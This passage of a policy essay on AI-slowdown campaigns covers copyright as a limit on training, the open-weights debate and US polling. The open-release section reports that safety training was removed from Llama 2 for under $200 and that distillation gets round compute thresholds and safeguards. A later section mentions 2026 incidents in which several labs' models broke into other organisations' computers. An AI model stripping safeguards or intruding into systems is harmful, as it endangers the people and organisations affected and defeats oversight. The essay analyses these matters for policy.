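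In the United States, more than 400 people in film, television and music wrote to the White House in March 2025 to oppose requests from OpenAI and Google for the government to support training on copyrighted works without permission. In January 2026, about 800 artists backed a campaign called Stealing Isn't Innovation. They described unlicensed training as theft and recommended licensing deals instead.

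*Protect creators' rights*, Phelan's petition to the UK Parliament, is more precise about disclosure. It asks for developers to be legally required to name the copyrighted works they use, in enough detail for creators to "enforce their rights, negotiate licences and be fairly paid". It adds that "this isn't about rejecting technology". The petition had 10,463 signatures in late August 2026, enough for a written reply from the government but far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

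### How much training depends on unlicensed work

Copyright can slow frontier AI only if the largest training runs depend on works that developers haven't licensed, someone makes developers get consent to use those works, and either getting consent or doing without the works shrinks or delays those runs.

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes frontier models as needing billions of inputs, often copyright works. The leading companies don't publish full lists of their training data, so outsiders can't calculate what share is copyrighted. But they can estimate how much data a developer would have without those works. Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and freely licensed text that the French company Pleias assembled, holds about two trillion tokens, while Meta used 15.6 trillion to train Llama 3.1.

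At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the six-operations rule gives:

training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

Two trillion tokens are therefore enough for a run of about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, close to the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, and researchers found in 2023 that up to four passes work almost as well as new text. Four passes would raise the limit 16-fold, to 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, slightly below GPT-4's total. Matching Grok 4 at the same ratio would take about 41 trillion tokens.

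A rule that left developers with only text that is free to use would limit pretraining roughly as a compute cap at GPT-4's level would. It would not limit reinforcement learning in the same way, because the model learns from its own attempts and needs much less human writing. Developers probably relied more on unlicensed work in 2023 than they do now.

### Fair use in American courts

The American doctrine of fair use allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta* the same year, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use on the evidence before him, but warned that another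 author might win by showing that AI output floods the market for human work.

The first appeals court ruling on AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes, which are its editors' short summaries of points of law. A contractor then used them to prepare about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, calling the use "minimally transformative, at best", as reported in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The judges also cited harm to the growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

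The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, summed up its reading of the ruling in the title of an article, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). The ruling's reasoning about licences gives this reading some support, because every licence that a publisher sells to one AI company is evidence of a market that another company harms by copying without paying.

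But ROSS's tool only retrieved passages from court opinions, and the judges expressly distinguished it from systems that generate new text. They also stressed that ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free. A frontier developer can argue that no free substitute exists for most of what it uses. If judges accept that argument, developers' dependence on copyrighted work, which makes a ban attractive to PauseAI, would help their legal defense.

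Litigation is also slow. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters's 2020 suit against ROSS has returned to the trial court to settle damages and other issues, although ROSS no longer operates. If the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, it increases more than 15,000-fold in six years. Unlike a compute threshold, which applies before or during a run, a copyright judgment usually comes several model generations later.

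### The European opt-out and the case against LAION

The European Union has a written copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Under a 2019 directive, anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. For works on the internet, the opt-out must be machine-readable so that programs that collect web pages can recognise it. A separate exception lets non-commercial research organisations copy works even if the owners have opted out.

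The photographer Robert Kneschke is testing both exceptions in a lawsuit against LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that has campaigned for a public supercomputer. The suit concerns a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a description. LAION doesn't distribute the images, but it downloaded each one to check that the description matched. One of them was a Kneschke photograph on the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated copying. Developers later used the dataset to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

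Kneschke lost at trial in 2024 and on appeal on 10 December 2025. The Hamburg appeal judges accepted that LAION did non-commercial research and could use the research exception, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* They held that the general exception also applied. The agency had validly reserved its rights, but not in machine-readable form, and the judges left open what an owner would have to do today (photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026)).

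AG Bildkunst, a German alliance of image creators' groups, called the ruling a guide to getting round copyright, because a non-profit can collect works despite an opt-out and companies can then train on the collection. This worry is reasonable, but the ruling covers the making of the dataset and leaves later model training undecided, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* points out. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Its decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

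GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. According to the editors' summary on Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's legal database, the court held in November 2025 that lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are copies, and that the exception for text and data mining covers preparing the training data but not training the model. If higher courts agree, a rights holder could ask a court to stop the use of a model, which is a much greater threat to developers than a fee. The appeal was still pending in April 2026 (Förster, 2026).

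The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data. This summary is much less detailed than the list of works that creators want. The European Commission recently consulted on stronger measures, including a central register of opt-outs and a rule that courts would presume a developer had used a work unless the developer proved otherwise (Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026)). The presumption could make copyright much easier to enforce, but the Commission has not committed to any of these measures.

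### Britain's stricter law

British copyright owners have stronger formal rights. The government has concluded that several stages of developing a model in the UK probably infringe copyright if the developer lacks permission, according to *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. But the major developers mostly train outside the UK, and it is uncertain whether bringing the finished model into Britain infringes copyright. The photo agency Getty Images has taken that question to the Court of Appeal in its case against Stability AI. Lewis Silkin expects no decision before 2027.

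In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for a copyright exception with an opt-out. Its online survey drew responses from about 10,100 people and organisations, of whom 88% wanted to require developers to get licences in all cases and 3% supported the government's plan, according to News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026). Many answers repeated or built on campaigners' templates, so the survey is better evidence of organised opposition than of public opinion.

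The government has neither formally ruled out a commercial mining exception nor introduced a duty to disclose training data. In October the chair of a Commons committee had to ask which minister was responsible for the subject (House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026)).

| Place | Training without permission | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Depends on fair use, which two trial judges have accepted for language models | Whether appeals courts will agree |
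| European Union | Allowed unless the owner has validly opted out | Whether the exception covers training itself |
| United Kingdom | Probably unlawful for commercial training in the country | Whether the law reaches models trained abroad |

None of the three therefore has a general consent rule that reliably binds frontier developers.

### What Anthropic paid

The largest payment so far came from the part of *Bartz* that Anthropic lost. After Alsup's ruling, the company faced a trial over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and in August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists 482,460 works, so the settlement comes to about $3,100 per work before fees and costs. By April 2026, rights holders had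 claimed 91.3% of the works.

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it was earning revenue at a rate of more than $5 billion a year. At that rate, the settlement equalled nearly four months of revenue, and the payment for one book equalled about 20 seconds. This was a serious cost for a young company, but Silicon Canals reported that Anthropic could pay in four instalments ending in September 2027. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so the whole settlement would have paid for about two weeks of computing.

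At $2 per accelerator-hour, the money would have paid for ten training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the example cluster. Still, Anthropic kept its models and continued training.

Anthropic was also paying for how it had obtained the books. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have bought them and trained on them without asking the authors. Buying all 482,460 at $30 a copy would have cost about $14.5 million, a hundredth of the settlement. A developer that follows the ruling can therefore train on books for little more than the cost of buying and scanning them.

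Rights holders can still argue that the case shows how copyright could become a barrier to training. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. At that rate, damages for every book on the list would have totaled $72 billion, more than 14 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. That risk probably helps explain why the company settled. But only owners who register their works with the US Copyright Office in time can claim these fixed damages, and most people who write on the internet never register anything.

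Whether copyright costs would limit training depends heavily on the price of each work. If an average book has about 130,000 tokens, the books on the list amount to 63 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the data used for Llama 3.1. At the settlement's price per token, all of Llama 3.1's data would cost more than $370 billion, which no developer could pay, but nobody charges that much for ordinary web pages. Cost alone would stop the largest runs only if a consent rule covered nearly all training data at prices close to those for books.

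The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* emphasised that the settlement creates no rule for other companies. The settlement also doesn't protect Anthropic from claims over its models' output or over anything the company has done since 25 August 2025. So far, copyright has mostly cost frontier developers money rather than limiting their training.

### How much a price slows training

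Even high licence fees might delay training by only a few months. If fees permanently took half of a developer's computing budget, its largest affordable run would be half as large. If training compute otherwise grew fivefold a year, the developer would reach any given run size about five months later (log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years). A fee of 10% would delay it by 24 days. Neither delay would grow over time, as long as the budget kept growing at the old rate. Only a limit on the data itself, such as the one PauseAI proposes, could lower the growth rate.

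Developers could also adapt to a limit on data by licensing collections, paying people to write, or training on synthetic data, which is text produced by other models. Supporters of a ban can reply that today's models learned from copyrighted work, so training on their output still benefits from the original copying. A rule could forbid such training, but inspectors would have to trace where each text came from. Synthetic data is most useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. These skills matter most for automating AI research, so a copyright rule might limit models' creative writing more than the abilities that worry safety campaigners.

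Relocation is already happening. The UK government expects developers to prefer countries with permissive laws, and names the United States, the EU and Japan as places where training on public works is lawful, or arguably lawful, under certain conditions. A state could respond by applying its rules to every model on sale within its borders, wherever the developer trained it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act supports this approach. The approach would work best in a large market and would not affect a model that a company or a foreign government uses only internally.

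A high price for data would also protect the companies best able to pay it. A start-up can't afford a $1.5 billion settlement or hundreds of licences. This is awkward for PauseAI, which presents the ban as a way to slow inequality. In *AI giants rely on British creativity. They should pay for it*, Huston favours collective licensing, which gives developers access to many owners' work through one scheme. The scheme could charge small developers less, which would help them compete but also make it easier for more companies to train models.

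Non-profit and open developers have even less money, and they are easier to sue when they publish their data. Anyone can search LAION's list for a photograph, whereas creators have little evidence to use in court against a company that keeps its dataset secret. The research exception protects organisations like LAION from this unfairness, but it creates the loophole that AG Bildkunst describes. Requiring all developers to disclose their training data would at least stop them from gaining an advantage through secrecy.

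### Where creators and safety campaigners part

The two movements have some formal links. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI both endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Newton-Rex has also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Of its respondents, 66% opposed letting companies train on publicly available data without permission, and 74% wanted companies to pay rights holders.

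Both movements can support disclosure. A list of training data would help a novelist claim payment and could help a safety inspector check whether a model had learned from material such as papers on dangerous viruses.

They disagree about what should happen after creators get paid. Clementine Collett of Cambridge interviewed 19 representatives of British creative industry bodies for the report that News Anyway covered. Many people she consulted thought unclear government policy had held back licensing, and they wanted help building a market. An Oxford institute has argued that stronger copyright is no barrier to AI innovation and could create a valuable licensing market, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). Huston wants developers to have legitimate access to British work "at scale".

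If these plans succeed, developers will get better data with less legal risk, and creators will earn money each time somebody trains another model. PauseAI hopes copyright will slow progress towards superintelligence, but a novelist who receives a yearly licence fee would have a financial reason to oppose the ban PauseAI wants.

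## Open model release: scrutiny of training against access to models

LAION, a Hamburg non-profit, answered the pause letter of 22 March 2023 with its own petition a week later. In *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked governments to build a public supercomputer and give away the models that researchers trained on it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Supporters of more scrutiny of training and supporters of more open models both say they want to make AI safer and less dependent on a few companies, but they disagree about whether outsiders should get the weights.

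### A CERN for open models

LAION feared that universities, governments and countries would come to depend on a few companies that reveal little about their technology. It asked the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to pay for an international laboratory on the scale of CERN, with at least 100,000 accelerators and oversight by elected institutions. Researchers would get the training data as well as the models, so they could study what a model had learned and which data it had learned from. Small companies could adapt the models without sending their own data to anyone.

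The laboratory would also do safety research. Experts would study high-risk developments in rooms with graded security levels, like those in biology laboratories, and design countermeasures. The authors rejected a slowdown because they expected companies and states to carry on "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to check that work.

In *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* (Smith, 2023), LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said the machine would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. The estimate was realistic for the hardware, since 100,000 H100s cost $3.4 billion at their release price. He wanted a board of professors, open-source researchers and business people to decide quickly who could use the machine, subject to "basic security checks".

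LAION's machine would be as large as the example cluster. With H100s, it would pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about a month, far beyond the limits in Sanders and Casar's bill and MIRI's draft treaty. LAION wanted its international laboratory to publish large models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty also includes an international laboratory, but it would be the only place allowed to train such models.

The petition doesn't say what happens if the safety researchers find a finished model too dangerous to publish. If the laboratory kept such a model secret, outsiders would again depend on an institution they couldn't inspect, though this one would be public. Schuhmann thought a democratic process should weigh the risks against the benefits, and gave the example of an AI that could cure cancer within five years but had a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster. The example makes the decision look easy, but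 Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger from AI over the next decade is at least ten thousand times higher, though he wasn't judging the release of a single model.

The petition collected 3,627 signatures, about a ninth of the total for the pause letter. LAION very probably never submitted it. openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023) gives a submission date of 1 June 2023 but also states that the petitioner never submitted the petition. LAION was still collecting signatures until 28 June, so the date can hardly refer to the delivery of the finished list. The platform gives the final status as failed, and there is no public record of any government receiving the petition.

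Some visitors to openPetition objected that LAION would train on copyrighted work, or that cheap access to powerful models could help people design lethal chemicals. A comment signed by Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher in Oregon, supported the proposed facility but complained that the petition oversold large language models, which he thought were too untruthful for most uses.

Nobody built LAION's laboratory. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared it to CERN. But these are meant to be partnerships with private companies, and there is no evidence that the petition inspired them. Powerful open-weight models still became available, mostly from Chinese companies. The example cluster could perform DeepSeek-V3's training run in less than a day, so developers needed far less hardware than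 LAION expected. But these companies generally publish the weights without the training data, so researchers have only part of what LAION wanted.

### Why a release can't be undone

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own machines or a partner's. It can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. If somebody finds a new way to misuse the model, the developer can change the model or take it offline. After an open release, people run their own copies and the developer can do none of this.

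Training a model to refuse some requests offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can train it further. In October 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported removing most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one accelerator and less than $200. Meta had also published a version without safety training.

Governments also have more control over closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department was able to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes. If Anthropic had released the weights, the order would have come too late to cut off access.

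The last point at which anyone can stop a dangerous open model is just before the developer uploads the weights, when testers can examine the finished model. Some campaigners place that point earlier, at the training run. Testing before release only helps if somebody has the power to prevent the release, which no American law clearly provides. A government also has less influence over a foreign developer's decision to publish than over the developer's supply of chips. And once the model exists, somebody could steal it.

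The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. American and British government testers published the first version of a preliminary assessment on 23 July, but they had no authority to delay the release, whatever they found.

Holly Elmore, an organiser of early protests for an AI pause, called a demonstration outside Meta's San Francisco office for 29 September 2023. She demanded that the company stop publishing model weights, a practice the protesters called "irreversible proliferation" (insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023)). The protest took place, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*.

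In the comments on Elmore's *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation* (2023), one person argued that Meta's models trailed the frontier, so the benefits for safety research might outweigh the small risks. Elmore replied that she worried more that Meta would continue the policy with stronger models. Another warned that most people see giving models away as virtuous, so a protest against it could make the companies with more advanced closed models look better. Elmore found the message harder to get across than she had expected and decided to return to the simpler demand for a pause. That difficulty may be why opposition to open release has never become a mass campaign, although releases would need approval from the agency PauseAI proposes.

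### Mozilla's statement and the fight over SB 1047

A month after the Meta protest, as governments met in Britain for the first AI safety summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued the opposite in its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The statement has 1,821 signatures, including those of Meta's Yann LeCun, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and LAION's Jenia Jitsev. The signatories call openness "an antidote, not a poison". They accept that people can abuse open models, but say the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes technology safer.

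The statement is less opposed to scrutiny of training than that slogan suggests. The signatories want regulators to have tools for monitoring large AI systems, and they acknowledge that they disagree about how developers should manage and release open models. Someone could sign it and also support compute thresholds. In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a more specific letter, whose signatories asked the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" over any regulation of publishing open models (Mozilla (2024)).

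California's SB 1047 turned the disagreement into a specific question of who is responsible for a model after its release. The bill didn't ban open weights, but it required developers above the threshold to take reasonable care that neither their models nor modified copies would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. After amendments, developers had to be able to shut down only the copies under their own control.

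Those amendments removed an impossible duty but left the developer responsible for modified copies. Responsibility would pass to someone else only if they trained the model further with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. At $2 per accelerator-hour, that much training costs about $42 million, so the original developer would have stayed responsible for almost every modified copy. Lermen's experiment shows why this worried open developers. If anyone can remove a model's safeguards for $200, a developer can show reasonable care only by making sure the model can't do great harm without those safeguards.

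Supporters could answer that a developer should establish this before it publishes something it can't take back. The bill would not have affected any open model of the time, since even the largest, Llama 3.1, was below the threshold, but opponents were worried about later ones. On 29 August 2024, Mozilla urged Governor Newsom to veto the bill, alongside Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, according to the forum post *Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*. Newsom's main stated objection, that the bill overlooked smaller models, doesn't favour either side. A rule based on danger instead of size would cover more open models.

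### The open-weights letter of July 2026

Kimi K3 alarmed American companies because it came close to their best models, and some officials in Washington reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models. The Commerce Department drafted rules as early as summer 2025, and later options included sanctions on Chinese developers and liability for American companies that host Chinese models (The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

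About 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, according to Park's *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn’t Show*. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations, including Amazon, SpaceX, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

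Many signatories would profit from what they recommend. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and many of the others want to reduce the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Decoder pointed out in *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, promoted the letter. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for the signatories' arguments, though these interests don't make the arguments wrong.

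The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still think openness may be one of the most important paths to safety because, as with open-source software, many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

Releasing a model's weights is only partly like releasing source code. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can read billions of parameters in the same way. Researchers who have the weights can still measure what happens inside a model as it works and repeat each other's experiments exactly, which most developers of closed models don't allow. The analogy fails for repairs, because people who want to misuse a flawed model will keep it even if the developer publishes a corrected one, whereas most users of open-source software have good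 reason to install a corrected version.

The signatories also want legal protections to be "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This rule is sensible for products that a company can recall, but if a model could help start an epidemic, waiting for demonstrated harm means acting when it is too late to withdraw it.

They are more convincing when they warn that a few closed models create single points of failure and leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. The order against Fable and Mythos had just cut off customers worldwide. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines can't lose it that way. But open models can be concentrated too. Alibaba's Qwen family is the basis of about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review, so a hidden flaw in Qwen could spread to thousands of other products.

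The signatories also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, which surprised Simon Willison (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*). They describe it as a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They would deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through targeted legal and commercial rules, but they don't say where lawful distillation ends. A company that trains a smaller model on its own model's answers is clearly doing nothing wrong, but it is harder to say whether a rival that pays for the same answers, against the seller's terms, is stealing or learning from a competitor's product.

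People who want to regulate training care less about the legal status of the outputs than about the effect of distillation, which gets round a compute threshold even when it is fully licensed. Distillation may also copy a closed model's abilities without the filters and monitoring that made the closed model acceptable to sell.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI, which it could do without releasing anything. His second is that people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves have goals their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may add to the second danger,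 but that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

Amodei proposes stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that targeted rules should deal with distillation. He rejects the assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He argues that an AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years.

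This objection is better than a general complaint about openness because testers can gather evidence on it before a release. It also exposes a problem with Amodei's plan. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might, since biological weapons threaten it too. Until it does, compulsory tests would bind American developers while Moonshot and DeepSeek kept releasing open models.

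Anthropic's business also benefits if customers have fewer free alternatives. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considered Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but warned that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Anthropic's lobbying might cover only the controls on chips and distillation that Amodei openly supports. OpenAI's reported lobbying is harder to reconcile with the letter it signed against "premature restrictions on open models".

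### Whether OpenAI can support openness and pacing

OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the request for tools to slow automated AI development, days after signing the open-weights letter. The Next Web described this as companies arguing opposite cases within a week. The split was clearer still at Meta, whose chief scientist signed the request on the day Mark Zuckerberg said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

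OpenAI's two positions are compatible as written. Pacing concerns the most capable models, above all those that do AI research, while the other letter asks governments not to restrict open models prematurely. A company could accept limits on its next frontier model and still release the weights of an older or smaller one. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before launching GPT-5 as a closed model. Epoch AI rates GPT-5 about nine points higher than gpt-oss-120b on its capability index.

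The arrangement works only if the models OpenAI gives away can't do what pacing is meant to control. Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. A regulator could enforce that wait inside Anthropic or OpenAI by checking their records, but it would be hard to enforce once a model that can do AI research is public, because thousands of people could start using it for that on the same day.

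A long slowdown would create a second conflict. If open models are four months behind and their developers keep working, they could catch up with a frontier that stands still for four months. They might take longer, because some of them learn from frontier models' outputs. But their progress would put pressure on the companies that had slowed down, and the open-weights letter defends the technique that helps them catch up. OpenAI can therefore hold both positions consistently if it accepts that open models above some level of capability must obey the same limits as closed ones, which the letter it signed doesn't say.

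### Kimi K2.5, a hard case for both sides

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of Kimi K3, on 27 January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, little more than half the European threshold. The example cluster could complete that run in 40 hours, for about $8 million at $2 per accelerator-hour. The model nevertheless scores level with the best models of the previous summer on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score.

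| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 (122 to 134) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 (144 to 154) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 141 (135 to 148) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 (146 to 158) |
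| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 (145 to 155) |

The index ranges for Kimi K2.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5 overlap too much to distinguish the models. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, but Grok 4 would fall below the European threshold only if its estimate were 50 times too high, so the main comparison still holds. Within seven months, a developer of open models had roughly matched Grok 4 with about one-ninetieth of the compute.

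General scores may overstate how capable open models are. Since January 2026, open models have been an average of four months behind on Epoch AI's index, up from an earlier figure of three. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and about six for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. The post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch AI's four months close to the government's eight. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, so the longer estimates are probably more accurate. Kimi K2.5 may therefore be somewhat weaker than GPT-5 in real use.

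Even so, most of the proposed rules would have missed it. Assuming that each rule applied to Moonshot:

| Rule | Line | Effect on Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No automatic safety testing, but the Commission could require it |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Training forbidden |
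| Amodei's compulsory tests | Sufficient capability | Depends on where regulators set the line |

The case therefore weakens the argument for stopping dangerous open models during training. An inspector watching for training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would not have noticed this one. A cap low enough to stop it would also stop much harmless work, and would have to be lowered repeatedly. Tests before release would work better because they measure the model itself, but they would need Moonshot's cooperation.

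Defenders of open release can say that models like Kimi K2.5 only give the public what companies were already selling six months earlier, but this argument leaves out safeguards. OpenAI sold GPT-5 with special safeguards against help with biological weapons. If Kimi K2.5 has similar abilities in biology, which a general score can't show, people can now use them without those safeguards.

Openly releasing last year's frontier models is easier to justify when the concern is hacking than when it is biological attack, because defenders can make better use of the lag between closed and open models. A company with early access to the best closed model can often find and fix many of the weaknesses in its own systems within a few months, before attackers can exploit them with an open model. Vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer than four or even eight months to prepare, so the same lag gives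 much less protection against a biological attack.

Tests of Kimi K3 support the first half of this, with some reservations. TechInformed reported that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against well-protected companies. Small businesses and town councils are more likely victims, and they are slow to install security updates.

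Open models can also help defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face says they can outperform commercial models at this, according to The Decoder. A bank that wants to simulate an attack on its own network may prefer a model that won't refuse the task and doesn't send details of the network's weaknesses to another company.

Kimi K3 probably stays below the American thresholds as well. It uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. By the six-operations rule, its pretraining would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP only after about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. Moonshot also says that its new design and training methods are about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as those of Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI). If that is right, the next model of a given ability will need still less compute.

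The model is too large to run on a home computer. At about four bits per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires roughly three eight-chip H100 servers. Anyone can rent those for about $48 an hour, at $2 per chip per hour.

The US government has so far not restricted the release of open-weight models. On 4 August 2026 the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Officials have since discussed making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to the same newspaper's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure might reduce sales but would not remove existing copies of the models.

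The US government has been more willing to restrict the hardware used for training. In November it restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers, to stop Chinese developers from training on machines in other countries (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026)). This is close to the first of Amodei's three measures, and it could delay Moonshot's larger training runs. It would do less to hinder another model like Kimi K2.5, which could be trained in a month on about 5,600 H100s.

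## What effect the campaigns have had

Since March 2023, campaigners have tried to change what the public thinks about AI, what the law requires and what companies train. To show that a letter changed opinion, a researcher would have to ask people the same question before and after it, or show it to a random half of a sample. A law's text and its sponsors' statements can show where an idea came from, but a bill usually passes or fails for many reasons. It is hardest to prove that a campaign changed a training run, because only the company knows when it had planned to start, how large the run would have been and why the plan changed.

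Events in 2026 make the campaigns' effect harder to measure. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these incidents and reports that support for the watchdogs' cause grew after them. The incidents also alarmed voters, legislators and executives, so a change in any of these groups after July may have little to do with a petition.

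### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans have favoured slower AI development in nearly every poll since the pause letter:

| Pollster | Date and respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, US adults | Six-month pause on some AI development | 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording |
| Rethink Priorities | Spring 2023, about 2,400 US adults | Pause on AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
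| AI Policy Institute | July 2023, 1,001 US voters | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Sentience Institute | 2023, US adults | Ban on AI smarter than humans | 63% in favour |
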